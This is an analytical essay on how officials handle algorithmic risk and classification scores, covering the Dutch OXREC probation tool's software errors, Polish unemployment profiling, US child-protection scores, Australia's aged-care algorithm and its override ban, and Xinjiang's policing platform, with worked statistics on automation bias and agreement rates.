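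Officers' training gave them little reason to doubt OXREC. The training material stated that the score only supplements their judgement and that they may depart from it, but staff heard in a training podcast that OXREC was reliable and that their own judgement without it was about as reliable as tossing a coin. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, while the published OXREC formula had an AUC of 0.68 in the Dutch test. Nobody measured the AUC of the version with the swapped formulas, which was probably lower.

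The podcast also suggested that when OXREC gives a low risk and the officer thinks it is medium, the officer could check whether the percentage is only one or two points below the threshold and, if so, adjust their own judgement. This advice assumes that a difference of one or two points is meaningful, but in the simulation the average error for general reoffending was about five points.

Officers completed OXREC after gathering all their other information. The software displayed the score and immediately prompted them for their final judgement of the risk. Officers who departed from the score had to give reasons. In 2023 and 2024, the officer's judgement matched the score in 78% of cases. For the three sexual-offence tools, the figure was 82.1%. The inspectorate warned that showing the score just before officers gave their judgement could cause anchoring bias, in which a figure people have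 just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. It also warned that the training material could encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It pointed out that the agreement rate cannot show what officers would have concluded without the score. They may often have reached the same view, since they and the tool relied on many of the same facts.

The inspectors interviewed only five officers, who described giving OXREC as much weight as their own assessment and having to think and explain less because of it. In doubtful cases the score could be decisive. Some also stressed that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. A larger statistical study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which the inspectorate cites, found that the OXREC score and criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgement of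 general risk, and that the score had the most influence on their judgement of the risk of violence.

The remaining 22% amounts to roughly 9,500 disagreements a year, some of which may have been signs of the faults. An officer who knew a long-term prisoner well might have doubted the category "low", written down why and chosen "medium". If officers had raised the category for former prisoners much more often than for others, a table of disagreements by length of detention would have shown it. But the probation service presents OXREC as a "mirror" for officers' judgement, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), another set of parliamentary answers. On that view, a disagreement is a reason to re-examine the officer's judgement, though it could equally be a reason to re-examine the score. The probation organisations had no regular evaluation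 in which anyone would have re-examined the score.

Outside criticism did not expose the faults either. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, argued that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. Members of parliament asked questions about it. The probation service replied that OXREC had no question about ethnicity, and the minister replied that the score selected by socio-economic status. The inspectorate found that neither had explained why the neighbourhood score could not stand in for ethnicity, and that the probation organisations had taken no steps to measure or prevent discrimination since. Van Dijck could read the formula but not the code, so the debate was about the published model and did not address errors in the software.

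### What an officer can see and what the centre can see

Even an officer who had distrusted the score and kept a record of every case would have been very unlikely to discover the error from her own experience.

Take people whose true risk of reoffending within two years is 39%, and a faulty score that puts it at 34%. Among 50 such people, the score predicts 17 reoffenders, while the officer should expect 19.5. The gap is 2.5 people. But the number also varies by chance, as the number of heads does in 50 tosses of a coin. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, which for n people with a true risk p is:

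standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

Among 50 people who each have a 39% risk of reoffending, the standard deviation of the number who reoffend is about 3.4. A surplus of 2.5 reoffenders is well within what chance would produce even if the score were right. With more cases, the error becomes easier to see, because the surplus it causes grows in proportion to the number of cases while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

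| Cases | Reoffenders predicted | Reoffenders expected | Gap | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 19.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 170 | 195 | 25 | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 1,700 | 1,950 | 250 | 34.5 | 7.2 |
| 43,500 | 14,790 | 16,965 | 2,175 | 101.7 | 21.4 |

Statisticians often start to take a gap seriously at about two standard deviations, which here requires around 380 cases. An officer with 50 new cases a year would need more than seven years to collect them, and then two more years to learn how the last ones turned out. She would also need to know whether the people she reported on reoffended, and officers often never find out. The probation service cites this lack of feedback as one reason for using a score.

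With a year's cases from the whole country, the gap is more than 21 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance. Only people at the centre can combine those cases, and they never meet anyone the score describes. Any shared score has this problem, because the officials who know the people being scored each have too few cases to see the error.

The calculation makes the centre's task look easier than it was, because it assumes that every error goes in the same direction. OXREC's errors went both ways. If 56% of people were scored 4.9 points too low and 44% were scored 6.2 points too high, the errors would cancel almost exactly, and the total number of reoffenders would match the prediction. An analyst who compared only the national totals would think the score was well calibrated. To find the swap, the analyst would have to compare predictions with outcomes separately for people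 who had been detained and people who had not. With tens of thousands of cases a year, both groups would probably be large enough to show the error.

A much quicker check needs no reoffending data. Someone enters an invented person's details into the software, calculates that person's risk from the published formula, and compares the two results. In 2018, testing one invented former prisoner with a drug problem would have exposed both the swap and the wrong weight in an afternoon. California's corrections department makes a similar check before it updates the CSRA.

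The inspectorate found that the Dutch probation organisations ran too few software tests to catch the faults, did no periodic validation, and had no single person or body in charge of the algorithms. What expertise they had was spread across the three organisations. Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate told NOS that the errors had gone unnoticed for so long because nobody checked the systems. The Dutch test of OXREC before its adoption may have made the lack of checks easier to overlook, since the organisations could truthfully describe the tool as validated. But the Oxford researchers had validated the formula, not the officers' software that was supposed to implement it.

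### The pause

In July 2025, the inspectorate told the boards of the three organisations about its first findings. That autumn, the organisations corrected the swapped formulas. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid also reported a few other changes to the software but did not specify them, so it is unclear whether the organisations made the necessary change to the six-month rule at the same time.

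For seven months, officers went on putting OXREC's percentages into reports for judges, although the boards knew the tool had serious faults. This continued until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. A member of parliament asked why nobody had stopped it sooner. According to the Tweede Kamer, the state secretary answered that a pause affected the daily work of many officers and that the organisations needed time to agree on new ways of working.

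During the pause, officers still assess the risk of reoffending with the structured questionnaire, and a colleague may review the result. The three scores for sexual offences remain in use. The probation organisations want to bring OXREC back because they believe it makes advice more consistent and efficient, but they have promised to verify all the software first. They are also investigating whether the neighbourhood and income inputs cause discrimination, and are repeating the validation on Dutch data.

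The government promised parliament a progress report in the autumn of 2026. In August 2026, the Algorithm Register still listed OXREC as "in development", in an entry last changed four days after the pause began. The entry describes the choice of weights as scientifically based and does not mention the software faults.

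## What officials do with scores they cannot check

The 78% agreement between Dutch probation officers and OXREC may reflect deference to the score, shared judgement or both. Deference is a problem when it becomes automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides this bias into omission errors, such as overlooking a dangerous case because its score was low, and commission errors, such as acting on a high score despite evidence that it is wrong.

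Officials can also trust a score too little. In algorithm aversion, people who have seen a tool make mistakes stop using it, even if it still predicts better than they do. In selective adherence, officials follow a score only when it fits what they already believe.

### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, every public job centre in Poland had to use a score to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The labour ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a digital rights group sued for them. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, uses the released rules to explain how the score worked. It was based on answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from the person's registration, and a job centre clerk chose the others from fixed lists during an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points,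 and being a woman earned one. A higher total was supposed to mean that the person was harder to employ.

People with more than 22 points went into the second profile, and people with more than 59 went into the third. The second profile gave access to the widest range of help, including vocational training and subsidised jobs. The third gave access only to outsourced services and special programmes, which few job centres offered. About 300,000 to 400,000 people a year were in the third profile. They got very little help finding work but kept free health insurance without having to look for a job.

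Clerks could change the computer's choice of profile, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, does not give the period or number of cases behind this figure. It reports that most clerks lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software recorded each change, and clerks were expected to type in a justification.

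This apparent deference is poor evidence of automation bias, because many job centres had a low opinion of the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. A clerk who accepts a score she considers useless has probably decided that contesting it would take time and might get her into trouble.

The 1% may also understate how much clerks influenced the result, since they entered most of the answers. For example, a man with 61 points belongs in the third profile. Four of those points come from giving "Obtaining health insurance" as his reason for registering. If the clerk instead records that he wants offers of suitable work, which earns no points, his total falls to 57 and he moves to the second profile. The change does not count as an override, and the clerk does not have to type a justification. AlgorithmWatch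 reports that in some cases decisions "might be adjusted to meet the expectations of the unemployed person", without explaining how. It also found that practice varied with office culture. In many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its result was one part of a wider assessment.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what officials do with wrong scores. The county's hotline staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records on the people involved. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The screen shows the highest score for any child in the case. If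 a child scores 18 or more for removal, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the software calculated some scores from incorrect data. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They excluded calls where the law required an investigation or one was already open, which left 11,802 referrals (reports about a family).

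Among cases displayed at 11 to 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not it was correct. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range.

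Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all cases with a "mandatory" label for investigation, and 57% of the cases that should not have had the label. This suggests that staff resisted some of the wrong labels, but they still sent these cases more often than referrals overall, of which they sent about 45%. Some of these families would have been investigated without the label, but nobody knows how many. Below the highest scores, staff treated inflated scores much like correct ones. They may have been cautious because a missed case of abuse can end in a child's death, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test this.

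Staff who ignored the tool would also have made decisions that matched the correct scores better than the faulty ones. But there is evidence that they used it. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. But they also found that staff investigated these high-risk cases at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference, it is not obvious how the label could have caused the rise. Perhaps the tool led staff to read every file more carefully, or perhaps there were too few large errors to measure their effect well.

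Either way, staff handled many individual cases correctly without discovering the fault. A screener who thought a 12 looked too low could send an investigator and take the next call, and the software would go on producing wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the facts behind each score.

### Explaining the score away in Douglas County

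Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, rarely let a score change their minds. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed whether to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, saw a risk score only after this discussion. It rated, from 1 to 20, the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. The model used 460 facts from past records but nothing from the new report.

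When the score matched the team's view, someone said so and the team moved on. Caseworkers found mid-range scores uninformative, and one called them "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for a fault in the score. One caseworker said, "I'm surprised by the score [but] it doesn't really actually change my mind".

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, the team looked again at the child's cuts, which might have been scratches, and reconsidered. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about dropping a sexual abuse report on a child who already had an open referral, so the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral.

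Caseworkers gave some good reasons for dismissing scores. For example, the model could not account for a child's very recent injury or a parent having just stopped taking medication. Other reasons were guesses. Caseworkers blamed high scores on a parent's drinking without knowing how much weight the model gave alcohol, and some expected the score to reflect parents' criminal records, which the model did not use. They had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the material. One team decided that a score of 19 was inflated because the model did not capture nuances of parenting. The team may well have been right, but it would have had no way to check whether the score was wrong.

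The statistical evidence from these meetings is weaker than the evidence in the transcripts. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72; the usual threshold is 0.05), but their margin of error is wide. With a score ten points higher, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about a third as high to nearly twice as high. A larger trial in the same county, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, found that caseworkers who saw the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The recordings also date from soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew researchers were watching.

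### Following a score when it fits

Eiermann and colleagues never saw a caseworker criticise a score that matched the team's judgement. This selective adherence was mild because the scores changed so few decisions. It does more harm when officials accept scores for one group of people and override them for another.

Alex Albright found in a 2019 study, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, that the racial gap in detention grew after Kentucky judges began to receive risk scores for bail decisions. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Overriding scores selectively like this can widen a racial gap even if the scores are fair.

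Officials' priorities also seem to affect which errors they accept. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research from Maryland, where human error had made some sentencing recommendations wrong. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Allegheny's hotline staff did roughly the reverse, catching scores that were too low and often missing those that were too high. The pattern in Allegheny doesn't seem to have depended on race. After the tool was introduced, staff investigated more of the highest-risk cases among both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children.

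### What an agreement rate can show

Officials and a score will agree fairly often even if neither influences the other. Suppose an officer and a score each independently rate 60% of people low risk, 30% medium and 10% high. Both ratings will be low in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), medium in 9% and high in 1%, so they will agree by chance in 46% of cases.

Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this:

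kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always agree. With 78% observed agreement, as for OXREC, and the invented 60/30/10 split, kappa is (0.78 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.59. The result depends heavily on how many people fall into each category.

| Low / medium / high | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 78% agreement |
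|---|---|---|
| One third each | 33% | 0.67 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 46% | 0.59 |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 67% | 0.34 |

In Poland, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. If clerks and the computer had sorted people independently in those proportions, they would have agreed about 53% of the time. If clerks accepted 99% of the computer's choices, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.98. Clerks in hundreds of job centres would be very unlikely to match a sum of points so closely if they were judging each person for themselves, so the Polish rate suggests that most of them made no separate judgement.

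An agreement rate of 78% is hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether the score changed officers' decisions. Two probation offices could each agree with the score in 78% of cases for different reasons. In one, officers would have agreed just as often without seeing the score, because they know what tends to lead to reoffending. In the other, they would have agreed in only 55% of cases, and they changed their minds in another 23% to match the score. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be the same for both offices.

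To tell the offices apart, someone has to vary whether or when officers see the score. The agency could calculate the score for every case, hide it from officers in a random half, and compare it with their decisions. In the second office, agreement would fall from 78% to 55% when the score was hidden. The agency could also record each officer's view before and after showing the score. Neither test would show whether the officers were right to change their minds, because that depends on what happened to the people they assessed.

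### With and without the score

A large county in the western United States accidentally created something close to this kind of test when it introduced a child protection score in December 2021, because its case management system could display the score only in morning meetings. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the morning teams with the afternoon teams, which worked without the score. Vaithianathan has helped develop several such tools for US counties, so she has a stake in the findings.

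Haim and Vaithianathan report modest effects. In their most detailed analysis, use of the tool was associated with an investigation rate about 9 percentage points lower for low-risk and medium-risk families, and with little change for high-risk ones. The effects faded over time even as more teams consulted the score. They suggest that staff may have learned from the model or learned to disregard it, or that the model may have become less accurate.

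The comparison is less reliable than it sounds. Their abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would check whether the gap between morning and afternoon teams changed when the tool arrived. But they could not identify morning and afternoon meetings before that date because the timestamps were unreliable, and they concede in their limitations section that such a design was impossible. The abstract also mentions about 130,000 observations, while the main results use 6,845. In a simple comparison after the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what one would expect if the score reduced investigations. This difference may have other causes, since some kinds of report were more common in the morning.

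Haim and Vaithianathan also looked at the colour of the score on the screen, which ran from green to red. Teams were more likely to investigate families just above the line between orange ("high") and red ("very high") than families just below it. The two groups have almost the same predicted risk, so the colour or label itself may have influenced the teams. But most of the other boundaries made no difference, and teams were less likely to investigate when the score crossed from "very low" to "low", which nobody has explained.

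The best test so far is a randomised trial in another large Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomly assigned each household to have its score available to the teams or hidden from them, and kept the same assignment if the household was reported again. Teams heard the new allegation first, then consulted the score if it was available and discussed the case until they agreed. They wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

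High-scoring children were hardly more likely to get an investigation than low-scoring ones, whether or not the team could see the score, and the total number of investigations did not rise. One likely reason is that the score used the family's history to predict removal from home, while the law required teams to respond to the new allegation. Another is that the authorities had recently investigated many of the high-scoring families.

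Nevertheless, children seem to have fared better when the score was available. Grimon and Mills used hospital records to build an index of harm from six kinds of visit, including injuries and exposure to drugs. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child (p = 0.068). Someone who measured only how often decisions matched the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

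These results are promising, but not conclusive. The researchers had named the six kinds of visit in advance but not this way of combining them, and none of the six fell significantly on its own at the usual 5% level. They detected no effect on repeat reports or removals from home, although the trial was too small to show much about removals. Some support for the results comes from a temporary outage that prevented some teams in the score group from seeing the score. The children in those cases fared about the same as those whose scores were hidden.

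Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a long family history, which left teams more time to consider what had changed. The teams' notes fit this explanation, since teams appear to have paid more attention to family structure and changes in circumstances when the score was available. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases. If this explanation is right, a score can be useful even to people who don't follow it.

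The trial also offers a counterexample to the Kentucky judges. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but this gap largely disappeared when teams saw the score. However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the finding needs repeating elsewhere.

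### Why some officials defer and others do not

Polish clerks accepted nearly every result, while US child protection workers often did not follow theirs. The two groups worked under different conditions, but no one has varied those conditions one at a time in a working agency, so most explanations of the difference are conjecture.

Lack of time is a plausible reason for officials to rely on scores they cannot check. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on automated advice when they were short of time or the task was complex, though much of the research on automation bias concerns pilots and other operators of technical systems. Polish clerks reportedly had too little time to think about each profile. But Douglas County's teams spent only 12 minutes on a report and still formed their own view. When officials see the score may matter as much as how long they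 have, since those teams had usually decided before they saw it, whereas Dutch probation officers see OXREC's result just before they enter their judgement. An agency could test this cheaply by changing the order for some of its staff.

Independent information probably matters more. Allegheny's staff had heard the call and could open the same records that the faulty queries had misread. They had also learned to assess families before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that both helped but could not test either, and they ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. In Poland, the score was a sum of answers the clerk had just entered. The clerk might have learned much more about someone in the interview, but most of it had no place on the form.

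It is unclear whether the typed justification made Polish clerks defer to the scores. Writing it took time and gave supervisors something to criticise, but Allegheny staff also faced an obstacle. They needed a supervisor's approval to set aside a mandatory label, yet they declined to investigate about a third of the cases that had one. Approval may have been less of a deterrent because the supervisor then shared the blame if something went wrong, but nobody has tested that. The Polish ministry could have dropped the justification in half of the country's almost 350 local offices to see whether clerks there made more changes.

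Feedback on outcomes is the condition with the least evidence from real agencies. In experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. Officials seldom get to see mistakes this way. A hotline worker may hear that an investigator opened a case, but if she decides against a visit, she will probably learn that she was wrong only if someone reports the family again. In the western county, the score's influence on staff faded, and no one knew whether they had learned when to trust it or had stopped paying attention to it.

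## When officials may not depart from the score

Polish clerks and Allegheny County's hotline staff could set aside a result they disagreed with, even if it took some effort. Some organisations take that option away. They can forbid overrides, make them burdensome or dangerous to use, as Poland did mildly by requiring typed justifications, or give officials so little time for each case that nobody considers an override.

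### A ban in Australian aged care

Australia's federal government subsidises services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening for older people who live at home. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much each new applicant gets. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that an assessor fills in during an interview. It places the person at one of eight levels of a programme called Support at Home. Level 1 provides A$10,731 a year and level 8 provides A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. An error of one level can raise or lower a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

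The IAT classifies how much help a person needs. It does not produce a risk score or predict fraud, crime or harm. The federal health department developed it within government, so officials do not have to go through a vendor. The assessor has also just interviewed the person, for up to three hours in a complex case. Most of the other reasons why officials lose control of a score are therefore weak here, so it is easier to see the effect of a ban on departing from the result.

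The algorithm works in three layers, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. It first considers what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs. The last layer adds "compounding factors", which make life harder for one person than for another with similar abilities and help. The answers can include results from 11 standard clinical questionnaires. A second official, the assessment delegate, then formally decides the level.

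### How the override disappeared

The early versions of the tool had an override. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report on a 2026 Senate hearing, describes a small 2022 trial in which assessors practised on actors and could depart from the result. In 2023, the department collected 22,002 real assessments over three months to refine the classification.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed these data for the department, judging only whether they were good enough for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in its first year. It advised running such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Its remit did not include whether the algorithm would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also found that fewer than 3% of the assessments, or at most about 660, included the depression scale or either of the two incontinence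 scales, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the trial. The data were therefore most limited for some of the less common problems, where an assessor's own judgement might be most useful.

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* found that guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to override the result, while the manual of November 2025 forbade it. Providers and assessors said they had heard of the change only a few days before the launch. Yet the Senate hearing was told that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. If that is right, the department (DoHDA) was still telling assessors in May 2025 about a power that the government had decided about a year earlier to abolish.

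In its talking points for the launch, the department told assessment organisations that an assessor recommending ongoing home support "must" accept the outcome. Under the manual, assessors should not, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4. They could still override the tool to recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. A prepared answer on whether assessors could override the outcome for First Nations people began with "No".

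The override button stayed in the software, but an assessor who presses it has to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. An assessor who breaks the rule therefore creates a problem for her employer, which depends on the department for the work, so the ban also relies partly on the second method.

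Even the legal basis for the ban on overriding was unclear to some legislators. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) pointed out that rule 81-10, which sets out the levels, does not mention overriding, and that he had found the prohibition in a user guide. The department answers that the rule prescribes the criteria for each level and so leaves no room to approve a different one. The department's argument is probably stronger, because an official who must apply fixed criteria needs no separate rule against ignoring them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also concluded that the law gives assessors no power to replace the result.

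### The department's reasons

Greg Pugh, a senior official at the department, told the Senate inquiry that the old system had given people with similar needs very different outcomes, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20–25% of the old home care packages were approved at level four, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Older or sicker populations may explain some of that gap, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it.

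Another good argument for a fixed rule is that it protects the people still waiting for help. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. An assessor sees only the person in front of her, so a generous override is easy to sympathise with, but it makes someone else wait longer.

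The department also objects to calling the tool AI. It says the IAT is a "classification algorithm" that applies rules to an assessor's answers, and that it has no plans to use AI for these assessments. This correction is reasonable, but it does not help an assessor who thinks the result is wrong. In October 2025, an official wrote in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model", but noted that the published rules covered only the first two layers and left out the regression equations in the third. So for the first eleven months, an assessor could not have worked out a borderline result by hand from the published rules.

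An algorithm can also give the same wrong level to everyone with the same unusual condition. In June 2026, the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly rated their cases as less urgent than they were. If assessors had been able to override the tool, they could have dealt with these cases while the department worked on the rule.

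The aged care minister, Sam Rae, made a different argument in July 2026, claiming that a bill to restore the override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan (2026) reports these claims in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* and calls them unsubstantiated. The cost is hard to reconcile with the minister's view that the tool fails only a "small number of people". About 390,000 people were then on ongoing packages, and raising all of them by one level would cost between A$2 billion and A$8 billion a year. Unless his figure covered several years or included a very large bill for reassessments, he must have expected assessors to disagree with the algorithm a great deal, and nearly always in favour of a higher level.

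### What the assessor could still do

At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she was the decision-maker but could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that the delegate was a "check and balance" who made sure that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. By her account, the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

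Those answers do not include everything the assessor learned. She can write notes in free-text fields, which assessors in the trials said they valued, but the algorithm does not use them. The notes go into the support plan, which sets out how the person might spend the money. Pocock wondered how important the notes could be if they did not affect the level of care. Atkinson replied that an assessment is more than a level. That is true, but a support plan cannot add hours of care that the level does not fund.

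An assessor who disagrees with a level can still review the answers. At first she had to do this before finalising the assessment, because the software locked it afterwards. Since 29 June 2026, delegates have been able to return an assessment for amendment and compare the original and revised results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a "potential workaround" that spares the department from admitting a problem.

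The change helps if the assessor has ticked the wrong box, but if every answer is right and the level is still absurd, she has nothing to correct. She could describe the person as slightly frailer than he is, just as a Polish clerk could choose a more convenient reason for registering. There is no evidence of how often assessors do this. But the ban on departing from the score gives even an honest assessor a motive to do it, and each inaccurate answer would make the data less reliable for the people who are supposed to refine the algorithm.

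The person being assessed can ask the department to review the decision within 28 days. By early June 2026, the department had received 989 requests in about seven months, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* gives the results for most of the 606 requests the department had finalised.

| Result of review | Requests |
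|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

Of the reviewed decisions that the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 59%. This high rate is weak evidence of the error rate among everyone else, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a good case and some of the changes may have corrected an assessor's answers. The government has cited the low number of requests as evidence that the tool works. Critics respond in HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power* (2026) that older people and their families find the process difficult and unfamiliar. A frail 88-year-old may not request a review for fear of losing the help they have just received.

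Nobody has measured how often the algorithm gets the level wrong. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, has collected more than 150 examples of what it considers incorrect outcomes. Examples gathered by an interested party can show that errors happen but not how common they are. Recorded overrides would have been better evidence, because the department could have checked them for recurring conditions. At the Senate hearing, department officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged an outcome.

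### Attempts to bring it back

In June 2026, the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool and professional judgement had contributed, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

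That morning, Rae promised that delegates would instead be able to escalate a case to the "System Governor", the head of the department, who could exercise discretion. The Australian Greens, one of the bill's sponsors, complained in a press release, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), that this would cover only "outlier" cases. Escalation would also move the discretion from someone who has met the person, or works beside someone who has, to a department in Canberra.

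The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. He found the department's administration of the system unreasonable and recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that his investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct. He objected to the design of the system around the algorithm. He also found that the trials and consultations the department cited in its defence had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had published information on the classification algorithm on 6 October, but he was not yet sure outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

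The department only "noted" the recommendation for an override. The government expects to open its own escalation route, for exceptional circumstances, in January 2027, and has ordered an independent review due in the first half of that year. Anderson doubted the escalation route would be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. In November, a year after the launch, assessors still could not override the algorithms, and a Senate committee again urged the government, in an interim report, to change the law so that clinicians could do so at the point of assessment.

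### Danger in Xinjiang

An Australian assessor who selects the wrong option risks a difficult conversation about a contract. An official who cleared a suspect in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the government has interned very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, risked more serious consequences.

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that connects officials to the platform and had specialists reverse-engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the app sends officials on "investigative missions". If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, for example, an official visits, asks why, records an explanation such as new appliances or building work, and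 indicates whether the police should look further. Other behaviour that could attract attention included avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours. Officials therefore did check cases in person, but they were checking for an innocent explanation of behaviour that was usually lawful.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published several of the platform's internal bulletins in its *China Cables* (2019). One bulletin covers a week in June 2017, when the platform sent local authorities in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 people. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and detained 706 as criminals, together 67% of the list. Local officials may have cleared some of the other 8,023 people, put some under watch, or failed to find them.

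Another bulletin told officials to investigate users of a file-sharing app and to put people in "concentrated training" if suspicion could not be ruled out for the time being. This instruction affected officials' discretion more than the platform's mathematics did. An official had to detain a person unless he was confident enough of that person's innocence to put his own name to it.

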